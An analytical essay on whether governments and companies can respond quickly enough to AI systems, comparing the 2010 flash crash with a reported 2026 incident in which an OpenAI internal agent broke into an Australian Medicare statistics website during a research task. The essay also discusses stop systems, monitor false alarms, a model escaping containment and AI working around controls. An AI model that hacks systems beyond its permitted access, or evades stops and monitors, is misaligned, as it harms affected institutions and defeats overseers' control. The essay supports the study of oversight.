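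Yudkowsky considers reactor-like AI growth possible but not inevitable, and he also describes a slower scenario. It is based on economist Robin Hanson's forecast that AI could make the world economy double in anywhere from a month to a year. At that rate, if a government took three months to respond, the problem would have grown to between 1.2 and 8 times its original size.

### Thirteen minutes in 2010

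In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% and recovered within minutes. The two responsible regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, described the crash in *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). At 2:32 p.m. that day, a fund manager's computer program began selling E-mini futures, contracts whose price follows an index of 500 large companies. It had sold about 35,000 of them by 2:45, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

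At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. The safeguard triggers when the next trades would set off a chain of automatic sell orders and push the price outside a fixed range. Prices then steadied and began to rise, although the program kept selling until 2:51.

The regulators needed much longer to respond. CFTC's *STAFF REPORT ON MAY 6, 2010 MARKET EVENTS* dates their two reports to 18 May and 30 September, 12 and 147 days after the crash. The pause worked in seconds because the exchange had decided beforehand what to do and when. In June the SEC extended the idea to individual shares. A price swing of 10% within five minutes would now halt trading in a share for five minutes on every American market, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

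Even after the pause, some shares traded between 2:50 and 2:55 at placeholder prices that dealers did not expect anyone to accept. Some securities fell to one cent. Exchanges later cancelled trades in securities that had fallen by 60% or more from their 2:40 prices. The exchanges were slow, but they could undo some of the harm because they had records of every trade and authority over everyone involved.

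### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an internal AI agent at OpenAI broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) called this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

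Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages to reconstruct what happened. The agent got in at around 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email in a daily check on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later, and confirmed the flaw the following Tuesday. The Prime Minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

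| Stage | Flash crash | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Automatic, from prices | Up to 54 days, inside OpenAI |
| Reporting | Not needed for the pause | 29 days to the email, then 9 to the Prime Minister's office |
| Agreement | Settled before the event | Flaw confirmed after 5 days, policy response by November |
| Action | Five-second pause | Repairs under way 4 days after the email |

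News of the breach took 92 days to reach the Prime Minister's office, and 83 of those days passed before OpenAI told the government anything. A perfectly organised government would have saved at most nine days. If OpenAI had written to the government on 12 August, the total would have been about 63 days.

This case shows slow reporting rather than a superior mind. The agent did not have to outthink anyone during those 83 days, because nobody in the government knew there was anything to respond to. A human intruder who got in unnoticed would have had the same head start. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or of lasting access to the system.

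The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's (PM&C) *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* concludes that OpenAI's disclosure was inadequate in both timing and method. It also finds that the government's procedures work well for deliberate attacks but had not prepared officials to recognise a new kind of incident. Because officials were unsure whether this one was new, they were slow to consider what it meant for policy. The review recommends that the government consider compulsory reporting with time limits. *Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the government had backed the review's 18 recommendations by 11 November. A deadline could shorten the 29 days between OpenAI's record and its email, but not the 54 days before the record, when OpenAI had not yet found the incident.

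### Defenders with fast AI

Institutions can use AI to speed up their responses. A model could have read OpenAI's email within seconds and called the right person. Defenders can also have AI agents search their own software for flaws before anyone attacks it. These agents can have full access to the code, which an outsider often lacks. PM&C's review recommends more use of AI in cyber defence.

Even after finding a flaw, staff still have to test a repair and install it without breaking the service. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports an Australian government warning that AI is cutting the time between the discovery of a flaw and its first use in an attack from days to hours. Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) notes that attackers may also strike many targets at once. If an organisation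 has 100 systems and an independent 99% chance of repairing each one in time, there is a 63% chance that at least one will not be repaired in time.

Waiting for permission to act also causes delay. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports that the Australian Signals Directorate advises giving defensive agents more autonomy only as confidence in them grows. This is sensible, since an agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital's network could do more harm than an intruder. However, a defensive system that needs a manager's approval can't respond until the manager does, and attackers don't have to wait for approval. Defenders may also have weaker models, because AI companies run their newest models internally before anyone else can use them.

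Fast defence is therefore a good response where defenders have comparable models and can let them take limited, reversible steps without asking permission, such as temporarily disconnecting a statistics website. But few institutions would let an AI system shut down a power station without permission.

### Automatic stops

An institution can also make some decisions in advance, as the exchange did. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that also stops output if the system itself goes down. An agent writing 50 tokens per second would produce about 1,750 tokens in that time, or roughly 1,300 words, which leaves it very little room to do anything complicated.

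The 35 seconds begin only when a person or program decides to intervene. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The same agent would write 90,000 tokens in that time, and 10,000 agents would write 900 million. The Medicare break-in seems to have taken about an hour at most, so an alert after 30 minutes might have interrupted it or come too late, though it would still have been much better than 54 days.

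Harmful behavior by an AI agent is harder to detect than an abnormal share price. The exchange's safeguard only had to compare one price with a limit, but no single number distinguishes an agent researching medical spending from one breaking into a website to do that research. Monitors will make mistakes, and even one false alarm per 100,000 harmless runs adds up to 10,000 in a billion. A company that halts every flagged run loses a lot of work, but waiting for people to check each alarm makes its response slow again.

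A stop may also cover too little or end too soon. During the flash crash, the New York Stock Exchange automatically slowed trading in some shares. Some people told the regulators that this pushed orders to other exchanges and deepened the fall, while others thought it had helped. A company's control system similarly can't halt a copy of a model running on someone else's computers. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the regulators' advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if major news broke.

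Yudkowsky also notes that a reactor's uranium bricks don't try to push a control rod back out. A capable AI system, by contrast, might work around a stop that got in the way of its goal. Stops can also fail when people need them, as one at OpenAI did in September 2026, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The remedy is to have several independent stops and test them often, but extra stops add little if they share a weakness, which a capable system might find.

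### Slow physical action

An AI system that wanted to build or move something would have to wait for factories, lorries and laboratories, however fast it could think. These delays give people time to respond. Physical projects also need suppliers and workers, any of whom may become suspicious, and such projects often go wrong in ways that planning can't prevent.

However, much of what could go badly wrong involves no physical work by the AI system. It could move money, disable software or send persuasive messages, and the people and machines it reached would do any physical work. Physical steps are also not always slow by a government's standards. Three of the 72-hour laboratory deliveries in Yudkowsky's scenario could happen in a row in the nine days that OpenAI's email took to reach the Prime Minister's office.

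Extra time also helps only if somebody knows there is a threat. A three-month plan is slow enough for any government to stop, but the government did not know about the Medicare breach for almost three months. The slowness of physical action therefore protects against open threats, but much less against hidden ones. Its value depends on how well the institution detects threats, and delays in the factories do not improve detection.

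### Do corporations already show that people can keep control?

Large companies already know more and do more than any individual, yet courts, regulators and customers keep most of them in check. For example, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October to answer for the Medicare breach, and the company conceded that it had mishandled the incident (The Straits Times, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, 2026). If people can restrain an organisation with thousands of clever employees, they might also be able to restrain a clever AI.

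Comparing an AI to a corporation leaves out the AI's serial speed and internal bandwidth. AISafety.info points out that a corporation can't write an operating system in a minute or play great chess at one second per move, however many people it hires, and that ten thousand average physicists would probably not have invented general relativity. Corporations and governments both make decisions through meetings, so a regulator that takes three months to act is dealing with a company that also takes months to change course. Kwon appeared 109 days after the breach, which was soon enough only because the breach had done little lasting harm.

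Corporations also depend on people who can refuse an order, talk to a journalist or go to prison. These people restrain a company from inside, and an AI system would have no equivalent if its parts shared one goal. Even with such people, restraint can be slow. Cigarette makers spent decades disputing the evidence that smoking causes cancer.

The comparison with corporations does support the more modest claim that a government can restrain an AI system through a company while the system depends on that company's computers and money. This becomes harder as the company hands its own work to AI. AutomatedCorp, a company imagined by Greenblatt and Lifland, does 50 years of work in one calendar year, so a three-month inquiry would span more than 12 years of its work. Inspectors with equally fast AI could keep up with its records if they had access to those records from the start.
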